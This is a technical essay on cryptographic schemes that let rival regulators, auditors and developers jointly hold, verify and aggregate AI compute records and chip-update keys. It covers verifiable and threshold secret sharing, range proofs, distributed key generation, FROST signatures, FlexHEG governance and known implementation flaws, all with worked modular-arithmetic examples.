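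Suppose the first regulator holds the share 7 and the tag 4, and the auditor holds b = 3 and c = 8. The auditor accepts the share because 7 + 3 × 4 = 19, which equals c modulo 11. To submit 9 as its share instead, the regulator would need the tag 7, but it doesn't know b and has a one in ten chance of guessing the tag. With a 256-bit prime, the chance is negligible. The auditor learns nothing about the share in advance, because every possible share matches exactly one tag.

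The developer, as dealer, can again defeat the check by telling the regulator that b is 3, which lets the regulator compute the tag for any false share. Brickell and Stinson acknowledge a similar weakness in their own scheme, which fails if the dealer colludes with a participant. With Feldman's commitments, the developer could not help the regulator pass a false share, because only the share 7 passes.

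A dishonest developer could also give the auditor a false c, so that the auditor would reject the regulator's genuine share years later. Rabin and Ben-Or guard against this with a test at the handover. The developer issues, say, 40 tags for the same share with 40 matching pairs of check numbers, and the regulator asks the auditor to reveal 20 pairs chosen at random. If all 20 fit, the regulator can be confident that an honest auditor will accept its share later, because only one of the remaining 20 needs to fit. The developer can cheat without being caught only if the regulator happens to choose exactly the 20 good pairs, a chance of one in 138 billion. *Multiparty computation unconditionally secure against Q^2 adversary structures* (Smith and Stiglic, 1999) uses the same test in building a full VSS scheme from these tags. With 40 tags per share, the tags for the 113,000 segment keys would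 grow from 217 MB to almost 9 GB.

An outsider has no check numbers, so it has to ask the custodians. Cevallos and colleagues describe the usual rule, which for five custodians with at most two dishonest is to accept a share if at least three custodians' check numbers fit it. This works as long as most custodians are honest, but the outsider learns only the result of their vote.

| Defence | If two of five shares are false | Extra data for 113,000 keys | Who can identify a false share |
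|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman's commitments | The other three recover the secret | 11 MB | Anyone who can read the board |
| Spare shares | Recovery stops, or may give a wrong secret | None | Anyone who sees all five, if only one is false |
| Authentication tags | The other three recover the secret | 217 MB, or 9 GB with the test | Each custodian; outsiders need a vote |

### The advantage of submitting last

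None of these defences stops a custodian from withholding its share. Suppose only custodians 1, 2 and 3 are available, and the cloud provider and the second regulator send out their shares, 3 and 8. The first regulator combines them with its own share, 7, and learns the secret, but reports a technical fault instead of sending its share. The other two have only two shares between them and learn nothing.

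Simultaneous submission would not entirely solve the problem. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, assume that each participant wants to learn the secret and prefers that as few others as possible learn it. A participant's own submission doesn't affect what it learns, and if exactly two others submit, adding a third share only helps them. Withholding a share is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so a self-interested participant sends nothing. Adding rounds doesn't help if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody would submit anything useful in that round, so the same reasoning applies to the round before it, and so on back to the first. Halpern and Teague prove that every procedure with a known time limit fails for this reason, but that procedures of random length can work.

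Their assumption fits two rival regulators better than it fits the other custodians. An auditor gains little from being the only reader of a log, and a cloud provider that wants to protect the developer would prefer that nobody read it. In the model, participants care only about who learns the secret, but a real custodian might lose its role or pay a penalty for withholding its share.

The simplest remedy is to ask all five custodians to submit their shares. *Rational Secret Sharing over an Asynchronous Broadcast Channel with Information Theoretic Security* (2011) notes that when more than the threshold number take part, a participant who withholds its share cannot keep the secret from the rest. The first regulator therefore gains nothing by withholding its share if three others submit valid ones. It regains its advantage only when two honest custodians are unavailable.

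Custodians can also commit to their shares before revealing them. Each posts a hash of its share combined with a random number, and reveals both only after every hash has arrived. This stops the last custodian from changing its share after seeing the others', but it can still refuse to reveal its own. Authentication tags need a similar order, so Cevallos and colleagues have the custodians submit their shares and tags first and their check numbers second. If the auditor revealed its check numbers, 3 and 8, before the regulator had submitted its share and tag, the regulator could compute a matching tag for a false share.

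Tompa and Woll suggest hiding the real secret among dummies. The dealer shares a sequence of, say, 100 values, 99 of them recognisable dummies, and the custodians recover them one at a time until the real one appears. A cheater who doesn't know which round is real has about a 1% chance of cheating in that round, and the others stop if they notice cheating earlier. Each custodian's 3.6 MB of key shares would grow to 360 MB. Brickell and Stinson also point out that the scheme requires custodians to submit their shares simultaneously. A custodian who sees the other shares first can work out whether the round is real before deciding whether to cooperate.

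A sealed computer could make the order irrelevant by accepting encrypted shares, checking them against the commitments, and showing everyone the result once it had three valid shares. Cevallos and colleagues assume a comparable "reconstructor" that attackers cannot corrupt. Five institutions that recover a few segments a year could meet in one room to inspect and use such a machine, but its supplier might have built it to leak the secret.

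### Turning a failed check into evidence

When the first regulator's 9 fails the check, the other custodians know the share is false. To convince a court or another government, they also have to show that the regulator submitted the 9 and that they checked it against the right commitments. If every custodian signed the commitments at the handover, their signatures show which commitments apply. Each custodian must also sign the share it submits. Otherwise, the regulator can claim that it sent 7 and that whoever collected the shares changed it.

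The first regulator should sign a statement that identifies the segment, the recovery request and the commitments in force, as well as the share. When the custodians refreshed their shares in the earlier example, that regulator's share changed from 7 to 9, so a signed 9 is correct only under the new commitments.

*Beyond Optimal Fault Tolerance* (2025) defines a "proof of guilt" as a set of messages that could not exist if the accused party had followed the protocol. A signed false share does not quite meet this standard, because an honest regulator with a damaged disk might submit a 9 in good faith. The custodians can fix this by requiring everyone to check their own share before signing it. An honest custodian would then report a damaged share as lost, and signing a false share would always break the rules. A signed false share still would not prove intent, since the regulator may have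 skipped the check or an intruder may have stolen its signing key.

Other failures give an outsider less to go on:

- If the false share is unsigned, either the custodian or the collector may have altered it.
- If five shares disagree and there are no commitments, an outsider can identify the false share only by assuming that there is just one.
- If the auditor reports that the regulator's tag doesn't fit, the auditor may have made up its check numbers. Rabin and Ben-Or themselves describe the method as a weaker version of digital signatures.
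- If the dealer signed each share instead of publishing commitments, a false share with a valid signature points to the dealer as well as the custodian, because the dealer may have signed a second version for an ally.
- If the recovered key fails to decrypt the record and nobody checked the shares, any of the three custodians or the dealer may be responsible.

### When a custodian stays silent

When a share is missing, there is nothing to check and no signature to show anyone. *Vigil* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in the voting systems behind blockchains, where a participant can send its messages to only some of the others. An outsider cannot tell whether the participant withheld messages from the rest or whether they received the messages and denied it. Likewise, if the auditor says that the first regulator never sent its share, and the regulator says that it did,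 either could be lying.

Cheng and colleagues therefore require more than half of the participants to accuse someone for the accusation to count. In their experiments with 2% of messages lost, a threshold just above the number of dishonest participants the system should withstand led to false accusations against 91.2% of the honest ones. Requiring a majority reduced this to 0.002%. With five custodians, three would have to make the accusation, so two dishonest ones could not condemn a third by themselves.

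The custodians can avoid most of these disputes by submitting through the public board, because the impossibility result assumes that each participant sees only its own connections. As in PVSS, each custodian would encrypt its share for the recipients and attach a proof that the share matches the commitments. Everyone could then see who had submitted a valid share, without seeing the share itself.

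A cryptographic check cannot establish why a share is missing. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to annul its own election because one of three trustees had lost his part of the decryption key and all three parts were needed, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Anyone could see on the election page whose key was missing, as heise online reported in *WTF*. The association attributed the loss to human error, started a new election and decided that two of three keys would be enough in future. Rival governments might not accept human error as an explanation from each other.

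*PeerReview*, a system for detecting faults in computer networks, makes this distinction between falsehood and silence (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007). A participant is "exposed" when others hold proof that it broke the protocol, and only "suspected" when it fails to answer. The others can refuse to deal with a suspect until it clears itself by answering.

The custodians could adopt a similar rule in advance. Whoever wants a record posts a signed request with a deadline. By the deadline, each custodian posts either its share or a signed statement that it has lost the share or that a law or court order forbids it to submit the share. The others treat anyone who posts nothing as suspect and continue with the shares they have. A late but valid share clears the suspicion, although it may arrive too late for the investigation. An honest custodian may still come under suspicion, because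 a court may also forbid it to reveal that an order exists.

One missed deadline is weak evidence, but several can form a pattern. *Enhancing Accountability and Trust in Distributed Ledgers* (2016) separates violations that a party can "prove" from those it can only "claim", and has the parties collect claims over time for a possible investigation. If a regulator passes every monthly possession test but misses the deadline whenever the request concerns a particular developer, the other custodians have good grounds to replace it, even though they can't prove it refused.

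## Adding up compute use without opening individual records

A limit on computing usually applies to a total, so the custodians may not need to open any individual record. If a developer trains a model in several data centres, a regulator can learn the sum while each site's figure stays secret. Shamir's scheme suits this because custodians can add their shares without first recovering the secrets. Benaloh's *Secret Sharing Homomorphisms* described this property and used it to build a simpler form of verifiable secret sharing than earlier ones.

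### One total from several sites

Each data centre acts as the dealer for its own total. Suppose data centre A used 4 units of computing and data centre B used 5. A chooses the polynomial 4 + 2x + x² and B chooses 5 + x + 3x², both modulo 11. Each data centre sends every custodian a share, and each custodian adds the two shares it receives.

| Custodian | Share from site A | Share from site B | Sum (mod 11) |
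|---|---|---|---|
| 1, cloud provider | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| 2, first regulator | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 3, second regulator | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 4, auditor | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 5, international body | 6 | 8 | 3 |

Custodians 1, 2 and 3 submit only their sums and combine them with the usual weights: 3 × 5 − 3 × 9 + 1 × 10 = −2, which is 9 modulo 11. This total is correct because the sums lie on the polynomial 9 + 3x + 4x², whose value at zero is 4 + 5. Custodians can also multiply a site's shares by a public number, which would let them convert hours on different chips into a common unit.

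The total itself can reveal individual figures. Site A can subtract its own 4 from the total of 9 and learn that site B used 5. Two rival companies could therefore work out each other's compute use, and among three, any two could combine their figures to work out the third's.

The custodians can also recover individual values. Any three who pool their original shares from site A can recover its value, 4. Erasing the original shares would prevent this, but it would rely on a promise that nobody can verify, as a refresh does, and the custodians could no longer investigate a single site later.

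### Catching a custodian who adds wrongly

Adding the shares corresponds to multiplying the commitments. Modulo 23, site A posts 2^4 = 16, 2^2 = 4 and 2^1 = 2, and site B posts 2^5 = 9, 2^1 = 2 and 2^3 = 8. Multiplying these in pairs modulo 23 gives 6, 8 and 16, which are the commitments to 9, 3 and 4, the coefficients of the summed polynomial. Anyone who can read the board can do this multiplication.

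Suppose the first regulator submits 8 instead of 9. Without a check, the custodians would recover 3 × 5 − 3 × 8 + 10 = 1, and a total of 9 would shrink to 1. But the combined commitments require 6 × 8² × 16⁴ = 6, while 2^8 is 3, so the others reject the sum. (Real site totals are easy to guess, so the sites would use Pedersen's commitments, which combine in the same way.)

An honest custodian fails the same check if it leaves out a site whose report arrived late. The custodians should therefore post an agreed list of reports before they start summing.

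### A site that enters a negative number

The commitments don't restrict what a site may enter. If site B enters 10 instead of 5, the total becomes 4 + 10 = 14, or 3 modulo 11. Entering 10 has the same effect as entering −1, so site B has hidden its own computing and cancelled part of site A's. With a 256-bit prime q, a site could enter q − 40,000,000 and take 40 million GPU-hours off the total. Its shares would still be consistent, so every custodian would accept them.

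To prevent this, each site has to supply a range proof, which shows that a hidden number lies between zero and a stated maximum. A natural maximum is the site's capacity. For example, a site with 50,000 chips can use at most 16.8 million GPU-hours in two weeks.

The usual method splits the number into binary digits. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies a version that works for any maximum. For a maximum of 5, it uses three digits worth 1, 2 and 2. Site A's 4 becomes 0, 1, 1 and site B's 5 becomes 1, 1, 1. No choice of zeros and ones gives 10. The site shares each digit separately, and the custodians compute their shares of the weighted sum themselves.

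The site must then prove that every digit b is 0 or 1, which is true exactly when b × (b − 1) = 0. A site that tried to enter 10 by using 10 as its first digit would fail this test, because 10 × 9 = 90, which is 2 modulo 11, not 0.

The prime must also be larger than the number of sites times the maximum. With a prime of 11 and a maximum of 5 per site, two sites can total at most 10, which fits. A third honest site could bring the total to 15, which would wrap around to 4.

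### Validity proofs in Prio

Checking b × (b − 1) = 0 on shares is harder than adding because it involves a multiplication. If each custodian multiplies its shares of two secrets, the products lie on a polynomial of degree four instead of two, so recovering the answer takes five custodians instead of three. Another multiplication would raise the degree again, so the custodians have to exchange messages after each one to bring it back down.

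*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) avoids most of this work by having the party that enters the data do the multiplications. Prio collects statistics from large numbers of phones and other devices, and a few servers add up the shares. Instead of polynomials, it uses random shares that add up to the secret, so recovering the secret requires every server.

A site that enters the digit 10 would have to prove that 10 × 9 = 0. The proof works like this:

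1. The site draws two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and forms the lines f(x) = 3 + 7x and g(x) = 5 + 4x. At x = 1 they equal the two factors, 10 and 9.
2. It multiplies the lines to get h(x) = 4 + 3x + 6x² and sends the servers shares of the coefficients, along with shares of the 3 and the 5.
3. The servers derive shares of f and g from these and from their shares of the digit. They pick a random number r and check that f(r) × g(r) = h(r).
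4. If the check passes, they open h(1), which should be 0.

Here h(1) is 2, so an honest proof exposes the bad digit. The site could send a false polynomial such as 4 + 3x + 4x², which equals 0 at x = 1. But if the servers pick r = 2, they get f(2) × g(2) = 6 × 2 = 1, while the false polynomial gives 4. The false polynomial matches f(r) × g(r) only at r = 0, so this cheat would succeed one time in eleven.

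A single test can cover many multiplications. If it covers M of them, a cheating site passes with probability at most (2M + 1)/q, which is negligible for a number with a few dozen digits and a prime q of around 128 bits. The servers still have to multiply f(r) by g(r) themselves, but the site supplies random numbers that let them do so by sending one message each.

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh tested the system on five servers around the world. The servers ran 5.7 times slower than a system with no privacy protections, compared with 267 times slower when they used conventional zero-knowledge proofs (which prove a statement is true without revealing anything else). For a survey of 434 yes-or-no questions, each participant's device took 26 milliseconds to prepare its answers and proof.

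Prio is nevertheless poorly suited to detecting a dishonest custodian. It keeps the data private if at least one server is honest, but it gives a correct total only if all of them are. Barnes and colleagues note that a server can alter the result undetected by changing its own sum. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh accept this limit because protecting against bad servers would reduce privacy and speed, and because operators could remove a faulty server by other means. A few known companies might be able to do that, but rival governments would first have to agree on which server was at fault.

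A dozen data centres reporting every two weeks don't need Prio's speed, so they could use the slower proofs and keep the commitments. Each site would commit separately to each binary digit of its total and use a variant of Schnorr's method to prove that each digit is 0 or 1. Anyone could then raise each digit's commitment to the power of its place value (1, 2, 4 and so on), multiply the results, and check that the product equals the commitment to the site's total. For a total with 34 binary digits, this takes roughly 5 KB.

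A range proof doesn't show that the number is true. In *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*, Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues (2026) distinguish "validity" from "correctness", and give the example of a user who spends 30 seconds on a task and reports 60. A data centre that used 10 million GPU-hours can likewise enter zero and prove that zero is within its capacity, so a correct total also depends on true meter readings from the site.

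### Where the internet standards stand

Prio-style aggregation is close to becoming an internet standard, though for a different purpose. The draft by Barnes and colleagues, dated August 2026, specifies an improved version called Prio3 and has the consensus of the internet research group responsible for cryptography. Geoghegan and colleagues specify DAP, a protocol that browsers, phones and servers would use to exchange the messages. By late October 2026, their working group had reached consensus on DAP, but the draft still needed revision and was waiting for a write-up and another document. Neither draft had become a published standard.

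Related drafts show interest in using DAP at several companies. *In-Band Task Provisioning for DAP*, by Wang and Patton (2026) of Apple and Cloudflare, describes a way to set up new measurements. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP) Extensions for the Attribution API*, by Thomson (2026) of Mozilla, adapts DAP for a browser interface that measures advertising.

Custodians of compute records could not adopt DAP unchanged, because it requires exactly two servers, though Prio3 allows any number, and it relies on a large number of participants to hide each one in the total. Two of its rules would still be worth copying. Each report carries a random identifier, so the servers can reject a report they have already counted. The servers also release the total for a given batch only once. If custodians published one total without a late site and another with it, anyone could subtract one from the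 other to find that site's figure.

### Proving that a total is below a limit

Sometimes even the total is confidential, and outsiders need to know only whether it exceeds a limit. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of 10^25 operations of cumulative training compute for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, point out that enforcement relies on developers' own reports.

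Addition alone cannot show whether the total exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 6 and the total is 9. Each custodian can subtract its sum from 6, which gives shares of the remaining margin, 6 − 9 = −3. But modulo 11, −3 is the same as 8, and no individual share indicates which of the two the margin is. If the custodians open the margin to find out, they also reveal the total.

The solution takes few resources if one party knows the total, as a developer that owns all the sites does. Anyone can compute a commitment to the margin from the public board. In the example, 2^6 divided by the combined commitment 6 is 18/6 = 3, which is 2^8. The developer then has to give a range proof that the committed margin lies between 0 and 6, which it cannot do because the margin is 8. If the sites count in units of 10^15 operations, the EU threshold is 10 billion units, which fits in 34 binary digits.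 The proof therefore takes about 5 KB, like each site's own proof, and the custodians don't need to help. Each site's range proof is still necessary, because otherwise a negative entry could lower the total.

If the sites belong to competing companies, nobody knows the total, and the custodians have to make the comparison themselves. They can do so with multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result from hidden inputs. For this comparison, they would

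1. jointly create a random number and hold shares of each of its binary digits;
2. add it to the margin and open only the masked result;
3. subtract the random number again, digit by digit, using shares;
4. open only the sign of the answer.

Creating the random digits and subtracting them takes about two multiplications per digit, or roughly 70 in total. In the simplest method, each custodian sends 32 bytes to each of the other four for every multiplication, so the custodians send about 45 KB in total for the whole comparison. Protection against dishonest custodians would increase the amount of data several times over, but it would still be small.

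Coordinating the custodians is the larger difficulty. With a threshold of three out of five, each multiplication needs all five custodians, so one that disconnects can stop the comparison. In *Holding Secrets Accountable*, Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) present a framework for auditing machine learning on private data. They write that multi-party computation scales "extremely poorly" with the number of parties. They also warn that parties may alter their inputs between the original computation and a later audit, and they check the inputs against commitments to prevent this. The custodians would need the same check if they made the comparison months after the sites reported.

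Proving a claim about the entered totals takes far less computation than proving one about the training itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that existing zero-knowledge methods would add about 500,000 times the computation used in training. At that rate, checking a run of 10^25 operations would take about 5 × 10^30 operations. The fastest system they discuss needs up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, and a training run involves millions of passes through a much larger model.

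Their own design would prove only randomly chosen steps, using commitments and hashes of network traffic much like those in the designs described earlier. They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run, not counting the cost of generating the proofs. Most of the extra cost comes from making the chips produce exactly the same result each time. These figures are projections, because the system has not been built. They list 13 open problems and expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months. The design doesn't yet cover training across several data centres, where the custodians would have separate totals to add.

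### Counting the same work twice

Double counting is hard to notice when totals are hidden. Suppose two data centres each perform 6 × 10^24 operations for one training run, and each reports the whole run. The custodians would recover 2.4 × 10^25 instead of 1.2 × 10^25. If the true total had been 6 × 10^24, the same mistake would have put the developer's recovered total over the EU threshold. DAP's identifiers would not help, because the two sites would submit different reports about the same work.

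A company can also benefit from double counting if the limit is a percentage. In Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure, 64% of computing goes to capabilities research. If the company counted the other 36% twice, the reported share would fall to 64/136, or 47%, without any change in its research.

The per-chip tally described earlier avoids double counting by keeping only the higher of two counts for each chip. Doing the same on shares would take a comparison for every chip, which for a million chips means at least 45 GB of messages among the custodians. It would be simpler to assign each chip to one site before reporting, and have each site report only the operations its own chips performed. Each part of a job that ran at two sites would then be counted once. The developer would have to show the custodians, or at least the auditor, an inventory of its chips, but not what any of them had computed.

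## Keys that custodians generate and use jointly

In the schemes described so far, the dealer already knew the secret. A developer that encrypts its own log gains nothing by keeping a copy of the key, because it has the log. Other keys would give their holder power over someone else. In the design by Petrie and Aarne, trusted processors enforce rules on AI chips, and the holders of signing keys approve changes to those rules. The processors could also stop a chip that has not received a signed operating licence for some months, so whoever signs the licences could shut down a data centre by withholding them. Custodians might also hold a single key that unlocks the stored records of several competing companies.

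Suppose the cloud provider creates one of these keys, splits it with Feldman's scheme and promises to delete the original. If it secretly keeps a copy, all five shares still pass the check, but the provider could sign an update alone years later, and nobody could distinguish its signature from the group's. VSS cannot detect this, because copying a key changes neither the shares nor the commitments. The custodians could watch a machine generate the key and then destroy the machine, but they would all have to trust whoever built it.

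### Generating a key without a dealer

Distributed key generation (DKG) avoids the problem by never creating the whole key in one place. In the simple version, which Pedersen proposed in 1991, every custodian acts as a dealer:

1. Each custodian draws a random secret and hides it in a polynomial of degree k − 1.
2. It posts Feldman's commitments to the coefficients and sends every other custodian a share.
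3. The custodians check their shares and settle complaints as they would with a single dealer, excluding any dealer who cheats or doesn't answer.
4. Each custodian adds up its shares from the remaining dealers, including its own. The sum is its share of the joint key.
5. Anyone can multiply the remaining dealers' first commitments to get the joint public key.

The table shows this for the five custodians, again with shares modulo 11 and commitments modulo 23.

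| Dealer | Polynomial | First commitment | Share for custodian 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, cloud provider | 4 + 2x + x² | 16 | 1 |
| 2, first regulator | 9 + x + 5x² | 6 | 9 |
| 3, second regulator | 2 + 6x + 3x² | 4 | 4 |
| 4, auditor | 6 + 10x + 2x² | 18 | 1 |
| 5, international body | 8 + 6x + 4x² | 3 | 3 |
| Joint key | 7 + 3x + 4x² (sum) | 13 (product) | 7 (sum) |

The joint polynomial is the one from the earlier examples, so the custodians hold the same shares, 3, 7, 8, 6 and 1. This time nobody has ever known the polynomial or the private key, 7. Two colluding custodians know their own secrets but not the other three, so the total is random to them. If the others had excluded the auditor, the remaining secrets would add up to 1, and the public key would be 2^1 = 2.

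### Biasing the key

In the simple version, an attacker who controls a few participants can make some keys more likely than others, as *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* shows (Gennaro, Jarecki and Krawczyk, 2007; journal version of a 1999 conference paper). The dealers post their commitments before the group settles which of them to include, so the attacker can work out the public key in advance and decide whether to stay.

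Suppose the international body wants an even public key. It deliberately sends the auditor a false share, and the auditor complains. The international body then multiplies the first commitments and finds that the public key will be 13 if it answers the complaint and 12 if it doesn't. It stays silent, the others exclude it, and the key is 12. In a real group about half of all public keys are even, so this choice raises the chance of an even key from 1/2 to 3/4. Two colluding custodians who can each stay or leave have four keys to choose from, which raises the chance to 15/16.

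The attacker doesn't learn the private key this way. Choosing among four keys makes any particular key at most four times as likely, which hardly helps anyone guess a 256-bit number. The bias still matters because many security proofs apply only if the key is uniformly random.

Gennaro and colleagues' repair hides the contributions until the list of dealers is final. The dealers first use Pedersen's commitments, which reveal nothing about the secrets, while the group handles complaints and exclusions. The remaining dealers then post Feldman's commitments, which the others check against the shares they already hold. A dealer who refuses or posts false values at this point can no longer drop out, because the others pool their shares of its secret and add its contribution themselves. If the international body refused, custodians 1, 2 and 3 would combine their shares of its polynomial, 7, 3 and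 7, and recover its secret, 8.

The repaired protocol needs an extra round of communication. Gennaro and colleagues found that the simple protocol suffices for a threshold version of Schnorr signatures, the kind described below. But five institutions that generate a key once every few years have little reason to avoid the extra round.

Both versions can fail if the threshold is too high. Sigma Prime's *Rogue Key Attack on Gennaro et al. DKG* describes an attack on polynomials whose degree is more than half the number of participants. Suppose four of the five custodians must sign a rule change, and three are dishonest. One dishonest custodian waits for the others' Feldman commitments, then posts a first commitment that cancels theirs and leaves a public key whose private key it chose. It doesn't know the exponent of that commitment, which would normally prevent it from computing matching shares.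 But only two honest custodians will check its shares, and a polynomial of degree three takes four points to fix, so it can pick those two shares first and then compute commitments that fit them. It then knows the whole private key, although signing was supposed to require four custodians.

A protocol can prevent this by requiring each dealer to prove that it knows its own secret, using Schnorr's proof of possession. The hash in the proof has to include the dealer's identity and the session. *Common Multi-Party Computation Pitfalls*, a collection of implementation mistakes, reports that the widely copied library tss-lib left both out until August 2023, so a participant could copy an honest participant's public value and reuse the proof that went with it.

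### Signing without assembling the key

With threshold signing, three custodians can sign an update directly from their shares of the joint key, without recovering the key. If they recovered it to sign, the machine that combined their shares would have the key from then on.

A Schnorr signature is Schnorr's proof of possession with a message added. The signer computes the challenge c by hashing R = g^w (where w is the nonce), the public key Y and the message. The signature is R and the answer z = w + c × s, where s is the private key. Anyone can verify it by checking that g^z = R × Y^c.

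Every step is a sum or a product, so three custodians can do it in parts. Each draws its own nonce and posts g raised to that nonce. Multiplying these values gives R, which everyone hashes with Y and the message. Each custodian then multiplies its share by its usual interpolation weight and by c, and adds its nonce. If the hash gives c = 4, custodians 1, 2 and 3 might compute:

| Custodian | Nonce | g^nonce | Share × weight (mod 11) | Contribution to z (mod 11) |
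|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, cloud provider | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 2, first regulator | 5 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 3, second regulator | 3 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Combined | 10 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The signature is (12, 5). A chip that holds only the public key, 13, computes 2^5 = 9 on the left and 12 × 13^4 = 9 on the right, and accepts the signature. The table shows the combined nonce, 10, and the private key, 7, for illustration, but no custodian or machine ever computes them.

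Custodians who sign several messages at once need more protection, because an attacker who chooses its nonces after seeing the others' may be able to forge a signature. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, June 2024) specifies a protocol that gives each signer two nonces per message. The signer multiplies the second nonce by a hash of the public key, the message, everyone's nonce commitments and its own identifier. If an attacker changes any of these, all the signers' contributions change. Signers must also draw fresh random nonces each time. Ordinary Ed25519, a common signature scheme, derives the nonce from the key and the message, but doing that in a group can let an attacker recover the whole key.

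A verifier for ordinary Ed25519 signatures accepts FROST signatures without modification. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) asks for the same compatibility from every proposal. By November 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, had collected 60 previews of planned submissions for schemes including threshold signatures, key generation and verifiable secret sharing. The call set a deadline of 19 October for complete submissions, but NIST has not yet confirmed new dates.

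### Tracing a bad contribution

Suppose the first regulator sends 10 instead of 9. The total becomes 6, and the signature fails. The others can find the culprit because the commitments give each custodian's public value, X(i) = g^s(i), and a correct contribution z(i) satisfies

g^z(i) = R(i) × X(i)^(c × weight),

where R(i) is the value the custodian posted for its nonce. The regulator's public value is 13 and its weight is −3, so the right-hand side is 9 × 13^(−12) = 6. The correct contribution gives 2^9 = 6, but the false one gives 2^10 = 12. The group can drop the regulator and start again with the auditor.

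Connolly and colleagues point out that this works only over authenticated connections. Without them, an impostor could send the 10 in the regulator's name. Authentication may convince only the recipient, so custodians who want to convince a court should sign their messages, as they would when submitting shares for recovery. A custodian that sends nothing is as hard to judge here as during recovery.

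A successful signature is harder to trace to particular custodians than a failed signing attempt. Any three custodians produce the same kind of signature under the same public key, so an outsider can't tell from it which three took part. If the cloud provider, the auditor and one regulator secretly approved an update that weakened the rules, the chips would accept it and the signature would not identify them.

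### One key for the whole log

Custodians can also use a joint key to decrypt records. For each log segment, the developer draws a random number r, posts g^r, and encrypts the segment under a hash of Y^r, where Y is the custodians' joint public key. To decrypt the segment, three custodians each raise g^r to the power of their share and combine the results with the usual weights as exponents.

If r = 3, the developer posts 2^3 = 8 and hashes 13^3 = 12 to get the segment key. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 later compute 8^3 = 6, 8^7 = 12 and 8^8 = 4. These combine to give 6^3 × 12^(−3) × 4 = 12, which is the number the developer hashed. Each custodian can prove that it used its real share with a proof like the one in PVSS, which shows that two values contain the same exponent. Opening one segment doesn't reveal the joint private key, so the other segments stay closed.

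Each custodian would then hold one 32-byte share instead of 3.6 MB of segment-key shares, and would need to test and refresh only that share. The developer would post about 3.6 MB of public values for the 113,000 segments. It would no longer deal shares, so it could not give custodians inconsistent ones. It could still hand over a segment that the key doesn't open, so the custodians would still need trial recoveries.

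### Separate signatures on chip updates

Petrie and Aarne's FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) design uses a simpler method for approving updates. Each approver keeps its own private key, and every chip's trusted processor stores the list of public keys. The processor hashes the new firmware and checks the attached signatures, ignoring any from unlisted parties and repeats from the same party. It installs the update once it has counted k valid signatures.

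When each approver signs with their own key, there is no joint secret to copy, bias or corrupt. Someone who steals one approver's key gains only one vote. An invalid signature doesn't count, and every installed update lists who approved it. Showing that a party did not approve something is much harder. Petrie and Aarne think it would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the party's private key, because the party, such as a regulator, could have signed a second update in secret.

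The chip's rule can also be more complicated than three out of five. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for changes to the whole system and fewer signatures for adjusting a parameter within a set range. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that a small group of major states sign every rule change unanimously. Each set of rules would expire after, say, three months, and a chip without a newer set would lock down. A majority could extend the existing rules, so one state could not halt the system by refusing to sign. For operating licences, a signature from any one of several states might be enough, so they could disable someone's chips only if they all agreed. Secret sharing adds nothing when the threshold is one, because each state would hold the entire key.

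Aarne and Petrie also consider a vote in which k of n can change the rules. They warn that a state without enough votes to block a change might face a coalition that throttles the kind of chip it mainly uses. They therefore expect major states to bargain for a veto.

| | Separate signatures | Joint key with threshold signing |
|---|---|---|
| What a thief needs to approve an update (three of five) | Three private keys | Three shares from the same refresh period |
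| Who approved an update | Named on the update | Known only if the signers kept records |
| Different thresholds for different decisions | Written into the chip's rule | A separate joint key for each |
| Replacing a custodian | New list of keys on every chip | New shares; chips keep the same public key |
| Error in key generation | Affects one custodian | Can disable the whole group's key |

The strongest argument for a joint key is that custodians can join or leave without changing the chips. With separate signatures, a chip that misses an update would keep accepting signatures from a custodian that had left. But FlexHEG already needs a way to force updates, and its licences can specify a minimum version number. The joint key also saves some space, but two extra 64-byte signatures add little to a firmware update. Separate signatures therefore seem better for updates and licences, where knowing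 who approved what matters most.

Signatures can't replace a joint key for stored records, because they can authorise a device to decrypt a file but can't decrypt it. The device would have to hold the complete key and wait for three signatures, and anyone who broke into it could read everything.

### Share numbers that wrap around

Published software has repeatedly set up joint keys incorrectly. *Disclosing Shamir's Secret Sharing vulnerabilities and announcing ZKDocs* (2021), by the security auditor Trail of Bits, describes two bugs in tss-lib, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance's threshold-signature library, and in most of its active forks.

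Custodians in the examples are numbered 1 to 5, but tss-lib evaluated each polynomial at an identification number that participants could choose. A participant numbered 0 would receive f(0), which is the secret, so the software rejected 0. But it didn't reduce the number modulo q before checking, so an attacker could choose q, which passes the check and has the same effect as 0. In the small example, a custodian numbered 11 would receive 7 + 3 × 11 + 4 × 11² = 524, which equals the secret, 7, modulo 11. During distributed key generation, the attacker would receive each dealer's secret this way and could add them up to get the whole private key. Feldman's check would not detect the attack, because the shares match the commitments.

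The same omission let two participants have different numbers that are equal modulo q, such as 2 and 13 in the example. Computing the interpolation weights requires dividing by the difference, 11, which is 0 modulo 11, so the software crashed. *Common Multi-Party Computation Pitfalls* adds that some implementations skip the term that would divide by zero and return a wrong secret.

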